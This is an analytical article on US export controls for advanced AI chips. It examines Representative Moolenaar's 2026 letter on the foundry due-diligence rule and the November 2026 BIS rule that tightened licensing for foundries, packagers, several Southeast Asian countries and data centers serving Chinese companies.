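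The August letter is much gentler. Warren had accused Kessler of "mismanagement", whereas Moolenaar thanked Kessler for the May 31 guidance, praised BIS's enforcement officers and welcomed its plans to hire more of them, which were part of a $450 million budget request, according to Legis1. Moolenaar presented the problem as a side effect of a decision he supported, so BIS could fix it without admitting a serious mistake. A fix would also have suited Kessler's account of the administration as tougher than its predecessor. Kessler (2026) had told a House committee that licenses were "being rubber-stamped" under the previous administration.

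### The argument

Moolenaar's argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Before 2025, Chinese companies and their fronts could get restricted chips by lying to a foundry about a chip's specifications and its final user. Huawei obtained millions of dies through Sophgo.
2. The Foundry Due Diligence Rule closed this loophole. Foundries and packaging companies must presume that chips made at the 16/14-nanometer node or a more advanced one are restricted AI chips and need a license for every destination, with some exceptions.
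3. The worldwide license requirement first appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS has said it will not enforce.
4. Foundries could therefore decide that they are free to send advanced dies to non-approved designers outside China without the checks in the foundry rule.
5. If they did, the risk of another failure like Sophgo would rise "dramatically".
6. So BIS should make clear that the foundry rule remains in effect.

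In the third premise, Moolenaar carefully called the worldwide requirement part of the foundry rule and said only that it had "first appeared" in the other regulation. On that reading, foundries still needed a license. Warren took the opposite view in the letter that the Senate Banking Committee published, writing that the foundry rule "does not itself require export licenses". Moolenaar treated her reading as a "highly damaging" mistake that foundries might make. If he had used her wording, a foundry that wanted to skip a license could have quoted a Republican chairman in its defense.

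He gave no evidence for the fourth premise, but there was some. In June 2025, a month after BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, an official speaking for the Semiconductor Industry Association called the rules on AI "incredibly unclear". Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025) reported that some of the association's members were unsure whether even the chip rules of 2022 and 2023 still applied. Other companies had heard that they could still use the license exceptions in the AI Diffusion Rule. A company needs an exception only if it would otherwise need a license, so at least part of the industry may have been acting as if the worldwide license requirement still applied.

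That fits Moolenaar's claim that many in the industry "already appear to have adopted" his interpretation. It also makes the danger less immediate, because the risk was that the industry, or a single foundry, might become less cautious.

Moolenaar did not mention that the Bureau of Industry and Security had extended a deadline in the foundry rule only four months earlier, which would have been useful evidence.

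### Guidance or a new regulation

Moolenaar offered BIS two ways to settle the matter.

**Guidance.** BIS could issue a document like the one of May 31, confirming that the "worldwide regional stability (RS) license requirement" still applied to exports from foundries. Regional stability is the policy reason BIS gives for the requirement. BIS could have done this quickly because the requirement was still in the regulations. It only had to say that its promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule did not extend to foundries.

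Such guidance would also have affected past shipments. If the requirement "remains in effect", a foundry that had shipped dies to Singapore without a license since May 2025 had broken the rules. Moolenaar seems to have wanted this, because he wrote that guidance would stop companies from using the other interpretation as "cover against any future enforcement actions". That would have been hard on a foundry that had relied in good faith on BIS's announcement, though BIS could have offered it a reprieve, as it had for data centers.

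His proposed wording mentions only foundries, but the rule also applies to packaging companies (OSATs). An OSAT that already held the dies could have argued that it needed no license to send the finished chips to the designer. The omission was probably an oversight, since his other proposal covers foundries and OSATs.

The bigger weakness is that guidance would have lasted only as long as the paragraph it interpreted. BIS had promised to repeal the AI Diffusion Rule, and the repeal could have removed the worldwide requirement that the guidance would have confirmed.

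BIS could instead issue a new regulation that formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and adds a separate worldwide license requirement for foundries and OSATs to § 744.23 of the export regulations. That section contains controls based on what a product will be used for, such as building supercomputers or making advanced chips. The foundries' requirement would then no longer depend on the general country rules in § 742.6, so BIS could relax those rules for Nvidia's sales to allies without affecting TSMC's orders from unknown designers.

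This would have taken longer to write, but it would have been much more secure. BIS could still have made it effective immediately by issuing it as an interim final rule.

Moolenaar did not mention that such a regulation would also have to preserve the AI Diffusion Rule's extension of US jurisdiction. If BIS had repealed the whole rule and added only the requirement he described, TSMC generally would not have needed a US license to ship a die made in Taiwan to an independent company in Singapore, because US export law would not have covered the die.

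Both proposals went further than the June letter from Senators Banks and Kim, which, according to the Taipei Times, concerned chips made for overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Moolenaar's proposals would have covered any designer that could not clear the foundry rule's checks, including one with no known link to China, such as a front company with a hidden owner.

### Limits of the complaint

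Moolenaar supported the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, calling it "an important action", because he thought the rule had threatened American exports of AI technology to allies and partners. He wanted BIS to keep the worldwide requirement only for companies that make or package chips, which would leave most sales of finished processors unaffected.

Moolenaar wrote that "to our knowledge" TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule since it took effect. The committee might not know of violations, because the foundries' quarterly reports go to BIS and cover only some customers. Moolenaar also did not explain how he had learned that foundries were complying. But the statement is notable because he was arguing for stricter enforcement and had a reason to report any violations he knew of.

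He also did not claim that any dies had reached China because of the doubt about the rule. Warren had gone further, quoting a Politico Pro report that the loophole "may be allowing an unknown number of high-end semiconductors to reach Beijing".

If foundries were already applying for licenses where the rule required them, the guidance Moolenaar wanted would have added almost nothing to their work and changed little right away. It would have guarded against a foundry that later stopped complying, so the case for it depends on how likely that was and how much damage one large order could do. The estimates for Sophgo suggest that the damage could be very large.

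### How far the Sophgo case supports him

Moolenaar's main example fits his argument less well than he implies. He wrote that the doubt concerned exports to designers "located outside of China". He then wrote that "these exports" had enabled Huawei to get millions of dies through Sophgo, but Sophgo was a Chinese company, as he acknowledged a few paragraphs later.

TSMC therefore already needed a license to ship a restricted die for Sophgo, but it shipped without one because it apparently believed the die was not restricted. The presumption would have corrected that belief, while requiring licenses for more countries would not have.

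The two parts of the foundry rule can be tested separately. In the table below, both customers understate the chip's performance, the die has about 65 billion transistors, and TSMC notices nothing else suspicious. The Singaporean company also hides its Chinese owner.

| Rules in force | Would TSMC know to seek a license for Sophgo's order? | Would TSMC know to seek one for the Singaporean company's order? |
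|---|---|---|
| Neither the presumption nor the worldwide requirement | No | No |
| Presumption only | Yes | No |
| Worldwide requirement only | No | No |
| Both | Yes | Yes |

Sophgo's order is therefore evidence for the presumption, but not direct evidence for the worldwide requirement. The hypothetical Singaporean order shows why BIS might want both. CSIS made a similar distinction, describing the AI Diffusion Rule as aimed at diversion through third countries and the foundry rule as aimed at Chinese access through chipmakers. It used the Huawei case as its example of the latter.

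One of Moolenaar's two possible answers is that foundries might have thought BIS's announcement cancelled the whole foundry rule, including the presumption. His letter describes that risk, and if foundries did make that mistake, a Chinese designer could repeat what Sophgo did. But a foundry's lawyers were unlikely to make it, because the presumption did not come from the AI Diffusion Rule.

Once the presumption made it hard for a Chinese designer to order a large die, the obvious next step for smugglers was to order through a company in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security had warned of such intermediaries when it issued the foundry rule.

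Moolenaar did not name PowerAIR, the Singaporean company that TSMC had dropped, and wrote only that TSMC had "cut ties with other firms over similar concerns". Naming the company and saying where it was based would have helped his case more than describing Sophgo again.

The worldwide requirement was worth keeping for foundries, mainly because of what a company like Huawei would probably try next. The Sophgo case shows how much a company can gain from a single successful deception, though it isn't evidence that the next one would come through Singapore.

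### The request for a briefing

Moolenaar asked BIS to brief his committee's staff by August 31 on two topics:

- its plans and decision-making on clarifying the foundry rule
- any investigations into chips diverted because companies had not followed the rule, and whether BIS had found such cases.

Staff could have used the question about plans to ask why BIS had issued guidance on Chinese subsidiaries but not on foundries. The question about investigations would have helped check Moolenaar's statement that foundries were complying. But BIS may not have been able to answer it fully, because it might not have known about orders for which a foundry had stopped seeking licenses.

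It is not publicly known whether the briefing took place. Neither BIS nor the committee had announced it by early December 2026, but congressional staff often receive briefings in private. On November 12, Moolenaar and the Republican chairmen of the House Foreign Affairs and Intelligence committees asked Kessler to appear before Congress about Nvidia and the Singaporean company Megaspeed. Their announcement, the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026), does not mention the August request or the foundry rule.

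Moolenaar had little power to insist. He probably could not have used the law Warren had invoked to demand records, because the House Foreign Affairs Committee has jurisdiction over export controls.

### Errors in the coverage

The House Select Committee on China announced the letter on August 10 in a press release, *Moolenaar* (2026), with a headline about restrictions "undermined by loopholes". In the letter, Moolenaar used "loophole" only for what Huawei and Sophgo exploited before 2025, and called the current problem an "ambiguity". The release quotes much of the letter but omits his request for a briefing and his statement that foundries had complied.

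The letter's background section also contains mistakes. It dates the AI Diffusion Rule to 2024, but BIS published it in January 2025. It says that BIS "rolled" the controls on foundries into that rule, but BIS published the foundry rule separately a day later. It also says that the Trump administration rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025, which contradicts Moolenaar's proposal in the same letter that BIS now formally rescind it.

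News reports added errors of their own:

- **Reuters.** Alper correctly explained that the administration had declined to enforce a different regulation, to which the foundry rule referred. But she reported that Moolenaar had called the foundry rule "a critical step". He had used those words for BIS's recent guidance on companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The mistake does not greatly distort his view, because he called the foundry rule "indispensable" elsewhere in the letter.
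- **Tom's Hardware.** The Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* article said that Biden had "signed a law" on foundries' customers. The foundry rule is a regulation, which BIS wrote and can change without Congress. More seriously, the article said that the administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. The announcement concerned the AI Diffusion Rule and did not mention foundries. If BIS had said what Tom's Hardware reported, there would have been no ambiguity, and Moolenaar would have been asking BIS to reverse a decision.
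- **Sputnik.** The Russian state news agency's Chinese-language service, in Sputnik's *美议员促商务部堵住漏洞，防先进芯片流入受制裁中企* (2026), wrote that the administration had halted the foundry rule before it took effect. Foundries had in fact been following it since January 31, 2025. The mistake probably comes from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS abandoned two days before most companies had to comply.

### Responses

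The Commerce Department, TSMC, Huawei and Sophgo did not respond to Reuters' questions about the letter. TSMC was still under investigation over Sophgo's orders, so it had good reason not to discuss its customer checks in public, even to confirm that it had followed the rule.

China does not appear to have answered the letter directly. Sputnik's article ends with remarks by He Yongqian, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry, accusing the United States of abusing export controls in the name of national security and disrupting the world's chip supply chains. But the spokesperson had made those remarks earlier, about US policy in general.

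BIS next addressed the matter publicly in its November 2026 rule. On the day the department announced the rule, Moolenaar welcomed it as "an important step in keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands". His statement, in the House Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), did not mention foundries or his August letter.

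## The Commerce Department's rule of November 2026

BIS ended most of the doubt about foundries with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. It did so by formally rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, and with it the worldwide license requirement that Moolenaar had wanted to save. Foundries now need licenses only for certain countries, buyers and uses. The rule keeps the presumption that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip. It also adds five countries, including Singapore, to the country list and removes some of the ways designers based in listed countries could overcome the presumption.

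BIS called the rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. It is mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from renting AI chips abroad that they could not lawfully buy, not to regulate foundries.

### Fewer ways past the presumption

Until November, a foundry could overcome the presumption with a datasheet from an approved or authorized designer. It could also do so, whatever the designer's nationality, with a low enough transistor count from its own packaging operation or an approved packaging company (OSAT).

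That is no longer so. In its summary of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes that it has reduced the options for designers in places that need a license for AI chips. Morrison Foerster adds that the location of the ultimate parent's headquarters matters. The most specific account, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) in South Korea's Electronic Times, reports that a foundry can no longer use either count if the designer or its ultimate parent is in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country, or in one of the five countries BIS has added.

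Together with the conditions of the January 2025 rule, that gives the following:

| Where the designer and its parent are based | Ways past the presumption before November 19, 2026 | Ways since then |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, or a country in group A:1 or A:5 | Datasheet, if approved or authorized; foundry's count; approved OSAT's count | Unchanged |
| China, Macau or another D:5 country | Foundry's count; approved OSAT's count | None |
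| Other D:1 or D:4 countries that need a license | Datasheet, if approved; foundry's count; approved OSAT's count | Datasheet, if approved |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Datasheet, if approved; foundry's count; approved OSAT's count | Datasheet, if approved |
| Elsewhere, such as the Philippines | Datasheet, if approved; foundry's count; approved OSAT's count | Unchanged |

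A Chinese designer cannot apply for approved status, so unless an exception applies, a foundry now needs a license to ship it chips of any size made at the 16/14-nanometer node or a more advanced one.

According to 이, BIS wanted to stop Chinese investors from setting up companies in Southeast Asia, splitting AI chips into smaller ones to stay under the transistor limit, and ordering them in Korea or Taiwan. A company could have ordered many smaller chips, such as the 29-billion-transistor version of Huawei's die, in separate packages and connected them afterwards. Splitting a chip inside one package would not have worked.

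Some Chinese companies may have been doing something like this. A source with direct knowledge told Reuters that some Chinese designers of AI chips could still use TSMC's 7-nanometer process before November 19 (*TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, The Straits Times, 2026). Reuters could not verify how they had arranged it. They may not have broken any rule, because AI chips that are slow enough are not restricted.

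The change also affects many chips that have nothing to do with AI data centers. *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of other outlets' reporting, lists Xiaomi, which is developing its own phone processor, and many Chinese designers of car chips among the affected customers. Industry sources told the Financial Times that they expected BIS to license phone chips after some delay. That would require some flexibility from BIS, because its policy before November was a presumption of denial for restricted chips shipped to China from Taiwan, and a phone chip counts as restricted unless the presumption that it is restricted can be overcome.

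An honest company in Singapore is also worse off. In October, TSMC could have cleared the company's 15-billion-transistor camera chip by packaging it and attesting to the transistor count. Now TSMC has to apply for a license unless BIS first approves the company as a designer.

### How much of Moolenaar's proposal BIS adopted

The regulation Moolenaar proposed in August would have rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and created a separate worldwide license requirement for foundries and for the contractors that package and test chips (OSATs).

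The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted only the first half of that. It lists "rescinding the worldwide Regional Stability (RS) license requirement" among the things the rule does, and its summary describes no replacement for foundries. Neither Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes nor the Korean report includes one. A worldwide license requirement would have been one of the largest items in the rule, so it is very unlikely that all three left it out.

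Moolenaar therefore got the part of his proposed regulation that BIS had been promising since May 2025. BIS also kept US jurisdiction over foreign-made AI chips going to any country, which he had not mentioned but his plan would have needed. His other option, guidance confirming that the worldwide requirement still applied to foundries, is now impossible because the requirement no longer exists.

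The November rule showed that the foundry rule was still in effect, which answered the simplest version of Moolenaar's question. BIS would have had no reason to narrow the ways to overcome a presumption that no longer applied.

The answer covers only shipments from November 19 onward. Repealing a regulation does not normally excuse earlier violations. If the worldwide requirement bound foundries after May 2025, a foundry that shipped large dies to Singapore without a license in 2025 still broke the law. But it now has a better defense, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in the new rule that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". BIS makes no exception for foundries in that statement, though it had told them to comply with the worldwide requirement from January 31, 2025.

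### The Singaporean order again

In the earlier example, a Singaporean company with a hidden Chinese owner orders 500,000 dies of Huawei's design, each with about 65 billion transistors. In July 2025, lawyers could have argued over whether TSMC needed a license. If the company placed the order in December 2026, TSMC would plainly need one to ship the dies to Singapore.

That result comes from the new license requirement for Singapore. TSMC can no longer clear a die by counting its transistors, but that makes no difference to this order because the die was far over the limit. It would matter if the company ordered the smaller version, which has 29 billion transistors. Before November, TSMC could have cleared that die by counting, and nothing else about the order would have given it reason to apply for a license.

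Suppose the owner sets up the company in the Philippines, which is on none of the lists. The move does not change the company's legal position, because its ultimate parent is still Chinese. Its chips need a license, and it cannot benefit from a transistor count. But TSMC does not know about the parent and treats the company as an independent Philippine one. The large die fails the count, so TSMC has to treat it as a restricted AI chip. TSMC can still ship it, because a restricted AI chip needs no license when it goes to an independent company in the Philippines.

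The table shows whether TSMC would know to apply for a license in each case, if it never discovers the owner:

| Where the company appears to be based | Die with 65 billion transistors | Die with 29 billion transistors |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, before November 19 | Disputed | No |
| Singapore, since then | Yes | Yes |
| Philippines, before November 19 | Disputed | No |
| Philippines, since then | No | No |

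The rule closes the gap in Singapore but confirms that it remains in the Philippines. BIS has now made clear that, for countries not on the list, foundries may fill the kind of order Moolenaar feared they might.

The company might not even have to move. As BIS describes it, the new requirement depends on where the chips go. A company in Singapore could ask for delivery to a warehouse in the Philippines, and TSMC would need a license only if it knew the chips were going on to Singapore or another listed place, or that the company had a Chinese parent. TSMC ought to find such a request suspicious, but the 2025 rule was supposed to replace checks that depend on suspicion, which are weaker.

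BIS has responded to this in two ways. It now requires foundries to look for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control of their customers to comply with its new controls on data centers. TSMC has apparently begun to do so. Two people familiar with TSMC's internal guidance told Reuters that it calls for closer checks on parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through intermediaries in Europe, Japan and the United States. These checks could well expose a careless front company, but they are less likely to expose one that a local businessman owns on paper.

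The commerce secretary can also add countries to the list, after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. If front companies moved to the Philippines, the secretary could add that country. But someone would first have to notice the move, and that might happen too late. Huawei had obtained most or all of its estimated 2.9 million dies before an outside laboratory opened one of its processors.

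The usual argument against a worldwide requirement, that it burdens honest buyers in friendly countries, has force for finished chips, which companies everywhere buy, but is weak for foundries. Most foundry customers are approved or authorized designers whose ordinary chips never needed a license, and BIS itself had expected few extra applications. It is hard to see what BIS gained from dropping the requirement for foundries that justified reopening this route.

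### Licenses for five countries

The requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil covers finished AI chips as well as dies, so it affects far more companies than the foundry provisions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The requirement adds to the older ones for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which BIS restored when it removed the worldwide requirement.

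Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. An American cloud company can therefore still equip a data center in Malaysia without a license, but a Malaysian or Japanese competitor needs one. BIS has posted instructions for the reports but warns that they may change.

BIS also kept the license exception for chips that private companies receive for development, production or storage. Morrison Foerster calls this and the worldwide jurisdiction over foreign-made chips major developments. Without the exception, a foundry might have needed a license just to have an Nvidia die packaged in Malaysia or Singapore, which both have large packaging plants. If BIS has also kept the condition that restricted dies must come from approved or authorized designers, a front company could not use the exception.

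Singapore's government said on November 16 that the country was a "trusted international business hub" and did not condone companies using it to get around other countries' laws. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reported that the government was discussing the details with US authorities. *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported on December 1 that Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere. Since BIS exempts American companies from the new license requirement, Anwar was rejecting the part of the rule that would have the most effect in Malaysia.

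BIS said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule, and that it might respond with import restrictions, further license requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. It might also add companies involved in the evasion to the Entity List.

### Data centers that serve Chinese companies

Before November, a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy AI chips could often rent them in another country. BIS had concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

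BIS has narrowed that position by controlling the chips. Under a new section, § 744.24, an exporter needs a license if it knows that AI chips will go into a data center that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The data center can be anywhere in the world. (Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, has a summary that puts the data centers themselves in arms-embargoed countries, which is wrong. It is their customers that are based there.)

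"Significant" means a combined total processing performance (TPP) above 12 million. About 1,900 dies like the one TSMC made for Huawei would reach that. Data centers that share resources and balance work between them as a single system count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. BIS reviews applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online retailers and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it considers them less of a security threat.

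The control also applies when a data center changes its business. For example, if an operator bought its chips for European customers and later rents most of them to a Chinese company, it needs a license at that point. Operators that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. BIS threatens those that do not get one with "future export restrictions".

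This control does little to catch a front company that orders from a foundry. A foundry must presume that an uncleared chip is meant for a data center, but it does not have to presume that the data center will serve Chinese customers. It needs a license under § 744.24 only if it knows the data center will serve them.

The lawyers' main complaint is that BIS has made what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that Chinese companies used remotely. An operator might contest them because, by Wiley's account, BIS had twice taken the view that remote computing was outside its rules. Morrison Foerster also advises the industry to consider commenting on the 12 million limit and on how BIS adds data centers together. It warns that exporters cannot rely on the usual allowance for small amounts of American content in a foreign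 product when they know of a prohibited use.

### Who wrote the rule, and what prompted it

BIS normally writes its own regulations, but in a November 15 press release, BIS (2026) stated that this one was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. BIS did not explain why. If the description is accurate, Jeffrey Kessler, the official Moolenaar had written to, may have had little influence over how the rule treated foundries.

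The stated purpose was to keep companies from getting around existing controls by using chips remotely in third countries. BIS did not mention foundries in the press release. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule came amid worldwide attention to the diversion of chips to China and predictions of intense oversight by Congress.

Part of that attention was on Jensen Huang, who co-founded Nvidia and led it for decades. Four days before BIS filed the rule, Moolenaar and two other Republican chairmen announced a second request to Huang in their inquiry into Nvidia and Megaspeed, the Singaporean company under investigation over Nvidia chips. The Commerce and Justice Departments issued their statement about Megaspeed on November 16, the day of the filing. The new limits on packaging companies have been described as fallout from the "Jensen Huang affair".

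The timing makes some connection plausible, but BIS names neither Huang nor Nvidia in its press release or its summary of the rule. Concern about Nvidia chips in Singapore could explain the license requirement for that country and the control on data centers. It does not explain the changes for foundries, because Nvidia is an approved designer and a datasheet is enough to overcome the presumption for its orders.

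Complaints from Congress about foundries are a more natural explanation for those changes. Senators Banks and Kim had raised the subject in June, Warren in July and Moolenaar in August, so the drafters had good reason to address it. But nothing public ties the rule to Moolenaar's letter in particular. BIS does not cite the letter in its announcement, and it did the opposite of what he had asked on the main point.

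Moolenaar welcomed the rule in a statement that the House Select Committee on China published on November 16. He said it showed that America was serious about closing loopholes China had exploited "for years", and that the country's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". (BIS was still licensing Nvidia's less advanced H200 for sale to China, which he had criticized.) The statement is weak evidence that he was satisfied with what BIS had done about foundries, because he issued it within hours of the filing and the committee introduced it as a response to the rules on remote access.

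China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

### Suspended orders at TSMC and Samsung

Within a day, TSMC ordered a halt to affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometers and below unless the customers obtained US licenses, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Chinese designers can generally still use its 28- and 40-nanometer processes, but only for chips without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Those conditions are stricter than the presumption, which does not normally cover 28-nanometer chips. TSMC was still under investigation over Sophgo, so it had good reason to be cautious. The company said only that it would comply with the new regulations "as applicable".

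Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC had also paused shipments to some chip designers from outside China while it checked them, according to Faisal. Shipments already on their way on November 19 could go ahead under the old terms until December 21 if they met certain conditions.

Some coverage made the rule sound broader or newer than it was. Faisal wrote that any chip more advanced than the 14- or 16-nanometer nodes was now restricted unless its developer was on a US government whitelist. That is roughly true for a designer in Singapore but false for one in Germany or the Philippines, because the designer's foundry can still count transistors. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, described the ban on foundries relying on a customer's specifications as new. Foundries had lost that option for most unfamiliar designers in January 2025, and they can still rely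 on specifications from approved and authorized designers.

In South Korea, the concern was about Samsung, which both makes and packages chips, and smaller packaging companies. Six of the 24 OSATs on the original approved list are Korean: Samsung, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semiconductor and Steco. The listing had been valuable because a foundry could send them dies from a small, unapproved designer and use their count to avoid a license. 이 calls this a "fast track" for orders from third countries. The fast track still works for designers in most of the world, but no longer for those in China or the five added countries.

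Samsung has also lost business as a foundry, at least for now. It stopped shipments to ByteDance and to Baidu's AI chip unit, Kunlun, according to a Seoul Economic Daily report that Faisal cites. Those orders come from Chinese companies building their own AI hardware, so BIS is less likely to license them than orders for phone chips.

The loss to foundries as a whole should be limited, because designers in the favored countries keep every option they had, and BIS says those designers bring in most of the revenue. The small Korean packagers may be more exposed if they relied on customers in Southeast Asia.

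### The deadline for authorized designers

Authorized designers still appear to have until December 31, 2026 to apply for approved status. Neither BIS's summary of the November rule nor Morrison Foerster's list of changes mentions a new date, and BIS had not announced another extension by early December.

The deadline matters much less than it did when BIS extended it in April, because a foundry can now ship a German designer's chips to Germany without a license even if the designer isn't authorized. The foundry would still need a license to ship the chips to a listed country, such as Malaysia, if no exception applied. Designers that sell in Southeast Asia therefore have the most reason to apply on time.

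BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027. It could still restore a worldwide requirement for foundries, or make things easier for honest designers in the five countries. One option is the Semiconductor Industry Association's 2025 proposal to exempt most chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors. Besides sparing foundries from counting transistors, the exemption could now remove the need for a license for a small designer in Singapore.
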